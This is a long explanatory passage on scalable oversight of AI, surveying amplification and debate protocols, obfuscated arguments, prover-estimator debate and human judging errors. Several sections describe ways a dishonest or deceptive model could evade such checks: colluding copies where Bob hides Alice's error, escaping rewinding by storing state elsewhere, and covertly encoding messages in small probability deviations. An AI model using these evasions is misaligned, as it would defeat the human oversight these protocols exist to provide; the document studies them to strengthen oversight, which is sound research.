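The most basic objection to factored cognition is that some human knowledge cannot be divided. A person who has seen many English phrases beside their French translations may translate a new sentence well without being able to explain how. They can use this knowledge only when they read the whole sentence, so copies of the translator who each see one word cannot use it. Some value judgments may also depend on knowledge that cannot be divided.

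Christiano accepts the translation example, which he credits to Wei Dai. In *Universality and security amplification*, he proposes to keep dividing tasks even though translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. He accepts this because he wants overseers to see only small, common questions, which he expects to be harder to use for manipulation. A large group of such overseers might still be able to learn. It could study dictionaries, read French texts and consult human translators, then store what it learned in a form that no single member needs to understand.

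This works only if the small questions contain enough to get the learning started. If they do, a giant table of human answers to simple questions would be enough to support reasoning of any sophistication. Christiano thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance each that it will rest on a basis people understand explicitly or on a messier one learned from human behaviour.

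The reply is weaker when the skill left undivided is decomposition itself. To turn "make the login safer" into useful questions, a person draws on a sense of what the speaker meant, what matters to a hospital and when to go back and ask. Much of this may be as hard to put into words as a translator's skill. If the system divides this step as well, it may take requests too literally and would be poorly placed to detect the mistake. The same choice returns if the system learns the skill from outside experts. An expert who sees the whole situation is more exposed to misleading input, but one who sees only fragments can't supply the knowledge the system needs.

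Ascription universality does little to help decide whether the loss is tolerable. A person with full human knowledge would not judge the limited overseer universal, because it lacks the knowledge that the person can use only on large inputs. One could instead judge the overseer from an equally limited viewpoint, but that would require a reason to think the viewpoint is good enough. Christiano acknowledges in *Towards formalizing universality* that this approach risks assuming the conclusion, though he thinks the problem is probably manageable.

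Debate avoids part of the objection because the debaters can read the whole sentence. If Alice mistranslates a word, Bob can point to it, and a judge who knows no French can look it up. This fails when each word is translated accurately but the sentence sounds wrong to a native speaker, because Bob then has no smaller claim to offer as proof. Recursive reward modelling divides the task the least of the three methods, because the rater can read the complete translation alongside the assistants' comments and use whatever feel for the language they have. This helps only if the work is short enough for one person to take in, and the hospital's 40,000 lines of code are too long for that.

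## How few human answers are enough in theory

When a question can be split into parts, a person may need to judge only a few of them. Theorists study how few using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. In one version of debate, a single human answer is enough, however long the argument. That result depends on assumptions about the debaters, the question and the person, and theorists have since tried to find out which of these assumptions they can drop.

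### The human as an oracle

Most recent proofs about debate represent the person with the human-judgment oracle O, which takes a question written in l bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. A written procedure M can include questions to O, and each answer takes one step. In the hospital example, M might be a review manual that requires checking whether each of the 40,000 lines in the software change could let an outsider in, with O giving the reviewer's answer for each line. The right answer about the whole change is defined as the one that following M to the end would give.

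*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the debaters and the judge consult the same oracle, O. When a debater consults O, the model uses what it learned in training to predict what a person would say, but when the judge consults O, a person has to answer. The number of times the judge consults O therefore measures how much human time a debate needs.

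O is a black box, so we can see its answers but not how it reaches them. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how a weak checker can verify an enormous computation by questioning one untrusted prover, a program that tries to convince the checker. That method doesn't work here because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the main theorems behind it become false when the computation can consult an arbitrary black box. The proofs of these theorems need access to the inner workings of every step, and nobody has the code for human judgment. Making two provers compete avoids this problem.

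### Debate with unlimited computing power

The first theorem about debate had no oracle. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H answers a question q directly, it can deal only with questions it finds easy. If Alice may first supply a statement, H can also deal with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. Each further turn adds harder questions. When Alice and Bob alternate for a polynomial number of turns, the answer is yes exactly when

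there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Questions of this form make up PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

One such question is how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ. Suppose n is 20, so the range has just over a million numbers, and Alice's count is wrong. She must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. Her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

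To play like this, Alice needs the true count and Bob needs to know which half is wrong. Both are easy to compute for a million numbers. But the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so for n = 200 it would take about 2¹⁰⁰, more than any computer could finish. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one may be able to build an argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent cannot find. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

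### Narrowing a long dispute to one step

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater no longer has unlimited computing power. It must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with no such limit. The judge does far less work than either debater and asks for few human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a precise form of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

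Their simplest protocol assumes that O always gives the same answer to the same question:

1. Alice writes a record of every step of M, including the answer she expects a person to give each time M consults O.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step, asking a person if the step is a question for O.

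If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step in her record doesn't follow from the entries before it, because otherwise the record would end in the right answer. Bob can find that step by carrying out M himself. If Alice is right and her record is accurate, she wins whichever step Bob names. The judge needs at most one human answer, however long the record is. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each line of the hospital's software change would need 10,000 hours, but in the debate the reviewer looks at only one line.

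This protocol relies on cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. For a language model, this only means running the model again without the earlier messages. Lying is harder because the copies have to give consistent answers, and the judge can request a few entries without reading the whole record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version without cross-examination, which repeatedly halves the dispute as in the prime-counting example. It also needs only a constant number of human answers, but the judge has to inspect a snapshot of M's entire memory at each halving.

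The debate can also start without a manual. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice can propose a plan for answering the question, justify the plan, and carry it out. M then becomes a general instruction to check each part of the justification and follow the plan, and Bob can attack a bad plan the same way he would attack a bad step.

The guarantee covers only conclusions that people could have checked by reading Alice's whole record, given enough time. The protocol cannot help if an AI system reaches a conclusion by a computation with no readable record of manageable length. Both debaters must also predict human answers very accurately on every question M might ask, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be too much to expect.

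### When people give different answers

People disagree, and one person may answer the same question differently on another day. A second protocol therefore treats O as random. Each question has some probability of a yes, and each time someone asks it, the answer is a new draw.

Randomness lets small errors accumulate. Suppose M asks 1,000 questions and Alice overstates the probability of a yes by a tenth of a percentage point on each. Every entry is almost right, but together they could change the result completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for any other oracle O′,

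|P(M says yes using O) − P(M says yes using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

K measures how much M magnifies small changes in people's answers. If M picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and returns its answer, K is about 1. If M outputs yes only when all 1,000 answers are yes, K can be about 1,000, because the small chances of a no add up. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² and does not depend on the number of steps.

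At each step of this debate, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. She and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together decide which answer goes into the record, so neither debater can control the result. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he may stop the debate, and the judge then polls people on that one question. In the caffeine example, Alice might say that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one of the studies. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The debater who is right wins at least 60% of the time, and that figure can be raised by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

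The number of human answers needed can be constant and still very large. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and polls 192d² ln 100 people. With K = 1, that is about 20 million answers for one disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a program for verifying proofs, using different constants, and a tighter proof could probably reduce the number further. But Alice's probability has to match the poll to within 1/(4d), or 1/600, and ordinary sampling needs some 360,000 answers for that margin.

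The Lipschitz condition also excludes some common questions. The protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 200 for 40,000 steps. Under a manual where the software change is safe only if every line passes, K could be about 40,000, and polling on one disputed line could take more answers than reading the whole change. A large K matters less if people nearly always agree about each line, because the majority of a few reviewers is almost a fixed answer and the simpler protocol is enough.

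### Counting the bits a judge reads

Debate Query Complexity, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the smallest number of bits of the input and debate transcript that a judge must read to give the right verdict every time. It measures how much the judge reads rather than how many answers humans give.

The lower bound on how many bits a judge must read comes from how few places the judge can reach. A judge who uses each bit to choose where to look next has two possible places to go after one bit, four after two, and so on. Over all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits each time can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places. If the right answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ has to be at least log₂ n, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. A judge who chooses places at random and may be wrong a third of the time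 can save at most about three bits.

The upper bound uses cross-examination on a circuit, which here is a network of gates that each combine two bits by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's gate number, then the value of that gate and the values of its inputs, for a total of

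log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

For a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 for the gate number and three for the values. Alice and Bob can also treat the judge's reasoning as a circuit. Alice works through the judge's steps and Bob points to a mistake, so the number of bits the judge reads stays logarithmic for every problem in PSPACE.

None of those 23 bits requires human judgment, because 20 of them are an address and the other three can be checked against a small table. But one human judgment can require a lot of reading. A page of 2,000 characters contains about 16,000 bits, yet asking a person whether the page describes a safe login procedure is one query to O. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change their count. They also return to assuming debaters with unlimited computing power and do not limit the transcript's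 length, so the 23 bits the judge needs might come from a transcript that no real debater could write.

### Arguments that can survive a wrong part

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater still has to work through the whole computation. If a claim splits into q parts at each of d levels, there are qᵈ questions at the bottom, which soon becomes too many. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob does not need to know which part of Alice's argument is false.

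Alice splits her claim into parts and says which of them are true. Bob first checks how easily her conclusion would change if she were wrong about some of them, and Alice loses if it would change too easily. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, with the parts that matter most more likely to be picked, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. This continues until they reach a question at the lowest level, which a person judges.

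Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If she is wrong about the claim, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the ones she listed as supporting it. If Bob checks one paper at random from that list, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false entry. If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false entry would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

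Bob gives each part i a weight tᵢ so that any set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, which is called the *fractional block sensitivity* and written ρ. He then picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the parts she got wrong form such a set, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table compares two kinds of argument with four levels each.

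| | A majority of 99 parts must hold, and Alice says two-thirds do | All five parts must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at the bottom | 96,059,601 | 625 |
| ρ | About 4 | 5 |
| Chance that one run exposes a wrong answer | About 1 in 256 or better | At least 1 in 625 |

For the majority argument, about 1,200 runs would expose a wrong answer 99% of the time, which is very little work compared with 96 million questions. For the argument in which every part must hold, Bob does no better than picking from the bottom questions at random. The hospital's question is of this second kind if one bad line makes the whole change unsafe. Li and colleagues think people should distrust such arguments anyway when each step depends on a fuzzy human judgment. That seems reasonable for a literature review, but a security reviewer often has no stronger argument to use.

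Every run that reaches the bottom ends with a human answer, so the protocol can require more human answers than doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better than ρᵈ queries. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this holds for each individual question. But their bound counts Bob's queries together with the judge's, and Bob could make many of those queries by predicting human answers, so the bound does not determine how many answers a person must give. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, handles the same class of questions but guarantees correct results only on average. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

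### Questioning one model many times

All of these protocols need at least one debater to argue for the right answer. If both debaters are copies of a deceptive model, Bob might not point out Alice's mistake. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes Bob and instead gives the judge control of the computer that runs the model.

The judge saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model has no memory of the first question when it answers the second, so it cannot adjust one lie to fit another. Its answers are therefore equivalent to a record fixed in advance. This method would fail if the model could store information outside the state the judge restores.

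The protocol works for procedures that are ε-robust, meaning that their result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human answers change. The model first commits to a list of predicted human answers. The judge then checks mathematically that the model's result follows from that list. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the list must be false, so asking people about a random sample will probably reveal a false entry. When ε is 0.3, the chance of missing every false entry is less than 3% with ten human answers and less than one in a trillion with 80.

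Guan and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how many answers the judge needs. A simple image classifier that saw six pixels at a time stood in for the human, and the procedure took a majority vote of 256 to 67 million of its guesses. The judge needed about 76 of these guesses for most vote sizes and 80 for the largest, where the model took about 60 times as long as it would have taken to compute the result directly. Because a program supplied the answers, the experiment measures how few answers checking can require, but doesn't test whether conclusions that depend on human judgment are robust enough for the method.

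Without Bob, a judge who reads only a random sample of the hospital's software change would probably miss a dangerous line. If one line in 40,000 is dangerous, a sample of 80 lines has a 0.2% chance of including it. An honest Bob who knows about the line would point the judge to it.

### Winning strategies have to be learned

A proof that honesty can win doesn't show that training will produce debaters who know how to win honestly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* treats this as a separate problem. Its debaters face a series of questions. They know a set of standards the judge might be using, but not which one the judge uses. After each debate they see the verdict but never the correct answer. The paper measures success by how few wrong answers the first debater proposes.

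Under these conditions, competition can keep debaters from learning the judge's standard. The paper constructs problems in which two opposed debaters never learn it, while two who cooperate learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts will reveal the most about the standard, but a debater who only wants to win has no reason to do this. These artificial problems prove that such cases exist, but nobody knows how often real questions resemble them.

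Learning is also sensitive to wrong verdicts. For any constant d above 1, there are problems in which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees correct answers except for k wrong ones, the number of mistakes is k plus terms that grow more slowly, so the learner's error rate eventually falls to the rate of wrong answers. In debate, the learner's error rate may stay several times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts.

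*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* also questions the usual assumption that a superhuman debater is one with more computing power. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, appears to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case, probably because it has learned regularities in the proteins that actually occur. If most of an AI system's advantage comes from learning such regularities, a theorem about differences in computing power describes only part of the gap between debater and judge.

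### What else a winning argument can convey

A debater can follow the rules, defend the right answer and still use the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* separates a debater's task objective, such as winning, from a latent objective, which is any other effect the debater wants the debate to have. Many arguments may win, so a debater can choose the one that best serves the latent objective.

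The paper works this out for the random-answer version of doubly-efficient debate. Suppose 75% of people would say yes to a question. With a tolerance of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, Alice can report 75.1% or 74.9% and the judge will normally accept either. She could use the higher number to send one message and the lower number to send another. Each round passes very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the paper also has Bob look for deviations that persist over several rounds. This adds to the judge's work and limits only this way of passing information.

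This result measures the information in the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it. A tenth of a percentage point would hardly sway a human judge, though another AI system reading the transcript might be able to decode the message. For a human judge, the more practical concern is that Alice can choose which true arguments to make and in what order. The theorems about correct verdicts do not constrain that choice, and the calculation for small numerical deviations does not show how much influence it gives her.

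### Answers that the proofs take as given

The oracle model counts every human answer equally, however hard the question is. The proofs also let Bob send the judge any question M might ask, so people must answer all of them reliably, including those that rarely come up.

Allowing random answers relaxes this requirement less than it may seem. Suppose 70% of reviewers misread the documentation and say that the hospital's clock counts in seconds. In the random-answer protocol, Alice is then correct to report 70%. Bob has no valid objection, and a larger poll only measures the same mistake more precisely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly.

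## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A debate narrows to one checkable claim only if Bob knows which part of Alice's argument to attack. Doubly-efficient debate ensures this by making Alice write out every step in a form a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this may be impractical. A model may answer a question quickly with shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument a person could follow might be as long as the training data. In that case, Alice has to summarise her argument and expand only the parts that Bob disputes. Bob must choose where to look before he sees the details, and sometimes neither debater knows where the mistake is.

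### Physics debates between people

OpenAI researchers ran into this problem in late 2019, when they tested debate with human players. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the physics defended different answers, one of them honestly, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Barnes told Filan (2021) that debate is easier than amplification to test with people, because a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people who have not seen the rest of it, while a debate needs only three.

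At first, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and Mechanical Turk workers judged the transcripts but tended to rush. The team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the results were still unreliable. The dishonest debater could often avoid the weak part of their argument. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied, and the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true.

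The team then structured the debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters made a short argument and objected to parts of the other's. The next round dealt with one disputed objection, and the judge decided the debate on the final round. This left less room to change the subject, but each argument was limited to 250 characters, too few to define every term. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

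Cross-examination, which doubly-efficient debate also uses, makes this harder. The honest debater asks copies of the opponent, saved before either step was attacked, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copies give the same answer, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If their answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes. If an answer was unexpected, players could return to an earlier round and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds could answer. They found cross-examination promising in several examples. But they tested their rules mainly by playing among themselves and looking for ways to win dishonestly, so they learned more about which tactics work than about how often judges are right.

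Cross-examination did not help when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the faulty step. A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. The team did not want to rely on this, because a judge who does not understand the subject would struggle to compare two large arguments.

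### The obfuscated arguments problem

Barnes and Christiano described the general problem in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a faulty step neither debater can feasibly find. Both may know the conclusion is false. For example, a computer can quickly show that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody has a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factors by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number.

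Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why a search for factors is suspicious. They were more concerned that they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. They also describe a general method. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. She then makes two claims:

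1. A is true.
2. If A is true, F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim fails because F is false, and if A is false, the first claim fails. Alice can defend each claim by splitting it in a similar way. Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims, so after seven rounds there are 128, and only one of them is false.

A sound argument can look much the same to the judge, because it may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains a mistake without saying where. In two partly expanded honest arguments about physics, the largest disagreement over a single claim at the bottom was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable". The team had selected judges who answered all five questions on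 a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

The honest debater could try to convince the judge that a flaw in the sound argument would have been easy to find. But the debater may be confident because it has solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it takes many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. They had hoped debaters could verify enormous arguments by exploring a small part of them. They now think the whole argument may have to be small compared with the computing power available in training.

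Amplification has a similar weakness. If H breaks a question into subquestions that X cannot answer, the tree may give a wrong answer that H cannot tell from a right one without expanding the whole tree.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one possible remedy. Bob makes up a similar problem whose answer he already knows and gives it to a fresh copy of Alice. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes himself and ask about their product. If Alice claims she can solve such problems but the copy gets this one wrong, Bob has shown that her claim is false. However, for some kinds of problem, making up a solved example is as hard as solving one from scratch. Alice might also recognise that she is being tested.

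### A hundred steps, one of them false

Suppose Alice defends the hospital's software change with a hundred-step argument that fails if any step is false. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. If Bob challenges a step at random, he finds the false one in one debate out of a hundred. In the other 99, the judge correctly accepts a true step and Alice wins, so training usually rewards the false conclusion even though the judge never makes a mistake.

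Human mistakes weaken this signal further. If the judge wrongly rejects one true step in a hundred, the false argument loses about 2% of the time and an equally long sound argument loses 1%, so about half of the false argument's losses come from the judge's mistakes.

Bob could instead say how likely each step is to be true. He can honestly give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, this commits him to a probability of

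0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

for the whole argument. But if Bob is certain that exactly one step is false, the steps are not independent and the probability for the whole argument is zero. If all the steps are either true together or false together, it is 99%. Bob therefore has to say how the steps depend on one another as well as how likely each one is.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to make use of this kind of uncertainty. Alice is the prover, who breaks up the question and chooses which part to pursue. Bob is the estimator and only states probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out these rules:

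1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities selects one combination. Alice gains points if the answer it implies differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
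5. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
6. At the last subclaim, a human answer replaces the random draw.

Alice also receives a small opening reward if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The points at stake increase with each round, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

In the hundred-step example, Bob can give the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%, with exactly one step false in every combination. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She also gets no opening reward, because a draw from 0% never matches her answer of yes. She then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If a person finds the step true, she gains 0.01 points, and if she has picked the false step, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

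0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice benefits only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, so a flaw hidden from both of them doesn't help her.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Now suppose that all hundred steps are true, and Bob lies by giving the same probabilities. Alice can pick any step, say that 99% is too low, and gain 0.01. But this may be less than the opening reward she would have received if Bob had been honest. With one layer of subclaims and ρ = 4, the opening reward is 1/4², or about 0.06. Bob therefore does better by lying, and Alice's honest argument fails.

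Li and colleagues' protocol also uses the number ρ to measure sensitivity. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. When all hundred steps must hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error on each step can make the conclusion wrong every time.

In the earlier example, where two-thirds of the published papers support a claim, ρ is 4. To deny that most papers support it and stay consistent, Bob must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about one of the papers. Alice can challenge him on that paper and gain at least 0.25, which is more than the opening reward he avoided. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob loses more from a late lie than he gained from earlier ones.

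The designers could set ρ to 100 to allow the hundred-step argument, but then the opening reward would be only 1/10,000. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest play would be so small that detecting it in training would take an enormous number of debates.

A real debate would also need to spread the hundred steps over several layers, because Bob's calculations have to cover every combination of subclaims. The bound on the size of these calculations includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims in a layer. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

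The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose Alice can answer every question her argument raises, and the argument is ρ-stable at every step. Then honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average over the protocol's random draws, where d is the number of layers, however powerful Bob is.

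The guarantee against a dishonest Alice does not require stability. For every strategy she might use, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. He can use Alice's own abilities and needs only moderately more computation than she does. The protocol therefore discourages false conclusions even when their arguments are obfuscated, but it may reject a true conclusion if Alice has no stable argument for it.

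A further theorem covers training. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy, knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can. At any such equilibrium, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that she can answer the subquestions and her arguments are stable, with each condition failing on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. If ε is 1%, ρ is 4 and there are four layers, she answers more than 95% correctly if each condition fails on no more than about one question in 100,000.

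*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that these guarantees concern average payoffs and do not ensure that the judge can tell who is right in a particular debate. The proof also gives no practical way to train Bob, because it constructs him by a procedure that needs the correct answers, and these may take exponentially long to compute. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, suggests that this is probably unavoidable without further assumptions. A safety case that relies on the protocol would therefore need separate evidence that training finds a good enough Bob.

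### Whether true answers have stable arguments

Barnes was impressed by the theory, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. A judge can always reject every argument that might contain a hidden flaw, and so avoid being fooled. She and Christiano had described the difficulty of doing this without also rejecting sound arguments, and she did not think the protocol solved their original examples. Her objection seems right for arguments such as the hundred-step one. Still, the protocol gives debaters a reason to avoid such arguments when they can find a stable one, without requiring the judge to recognise the obfuscation.

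How much this helps depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Barnes thinks it possible that most do, and that the honest players in the physics debates could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hopes for a protocol that can determine whether the debaters could have found a flaw if there were one.

AISI expects most practical arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, Alice has to interpret "safe" before she collects evidence about the hospital's software, and a mistake there could make all the evidence irrelevant. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows the correct answer at such points, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in natural language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for claims that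 rest on many pieces of evidence. The hospital's question fits neither category neatly, because one bad line of code can make the change unsafe and what counts as safe is partly a human judgment.

### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play both roles, Alice and Bob. They used versions of Meta's Llama with one, three and eight billion parameters, and questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages several thousand words long. Stronger language models stood in for the human judge. They trained Bob in every iteration but Alice only in every fifth, to give Bob time to adapt.

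Neither model learned its role. The smallest Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter models, Bob's probabilities were all close to 50%. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Alice's rewards stayed negative or near zero, and the smallest Alice hardly changed during training. The judge's answers were also noisy, which made the rewards an unreliable measure of the truth.

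Guan and Hou argue that the failures are structural and that good incentives in theory do not guarantee that models can learn from them. The experiment supports this only for the setup they used. They acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Since Alice barely changed, the results are also weak evidence of how a well-trained pair would behave.

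Their training method also required more judgment than the protocol does, because Bob learned from the judge's answers to individual subclaims, while the protocol needs a human answer only at the end. If real judges had to supply those extra answers, training would use up much of the human effort the protocol is designed to save.

### What the judge still has to decide

When nobody can locate the flaw, the judge in an ordinary debate can end up with a step chosen at random. That step may be easy to settle, but settling it gives little evidence about the conclusion. Alternatively, the judge can compare the two arguments as a whole, as in the debate about the pipes, but debate was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

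Prover-estimator debate still ends with a human answering one small question, but the human does not pick a winner. The payoffs depend on how the answer compares with Bob's probability. Stability also makes human mistakes less damaging. If people wrongly reject a true claim 1% of the time, their mistakes cancel out Alice's average gain of 0.01 in the hundred-step example, but only reduce a gain of 0.25 to 0.24 in the example about published papers.

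People still have to make some judgments about the whole argument. In the theorem, a fixed procedure determines what each combination of subclaims implies for the main claim. For a question in ordinary language, someone has to choose or approve that procedure. Ought's judges often failed at a similar task, accepting subclaims that did not establish the main claim. Someone may also have to decide whether the evidence is independent enough to make the argument stable. To notice a shared assumption like the one behind the hospital's ten test reports, a judge may need to know where all the evidence came from, which is far more than the last subclaim shows.

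## Human errors on the last remaining claim

In the hospital debate, a judge who misreads the line of documentation about the clock gives the win to the wrong debater. Training can still work despite occasional mistakes like this, but it works much less well if most people would make the same mistake, and even worse if a debater can predict it.

### Mistakes that a majority removes

Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of misreading the line. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three of them misread it, which has a probability of

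10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If the wording is so confusing that 90% of reviewers misread it, the same sum shows that the panel's majority is right less often than a single reviewer, who is right 10% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces this kind of result to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied group choices between two options in 1785. As a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each member is independently right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time.

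People might answer 10% of questions wrongly because one person in ten gets each question wrong, or because everyone gets the same tenth of the questions wrong. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but a majority vote of five people cuts the error rate to 0.9% in the first and leaves it at 10% in the second.

Most real panels fall somewhere in between, because their members share some of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives a formula for how much this matters. If n judges each err with probability p, and their errors have an average correlation of c, the variance of the panel's error is

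p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n.

If p is 10% and there is no correlation, going from one judge to five cuts the variance from 0.09 to 0.018. If the correlation is 0.5, five judges cut it only to 0.054, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.045.

### When a debater chooses the claim

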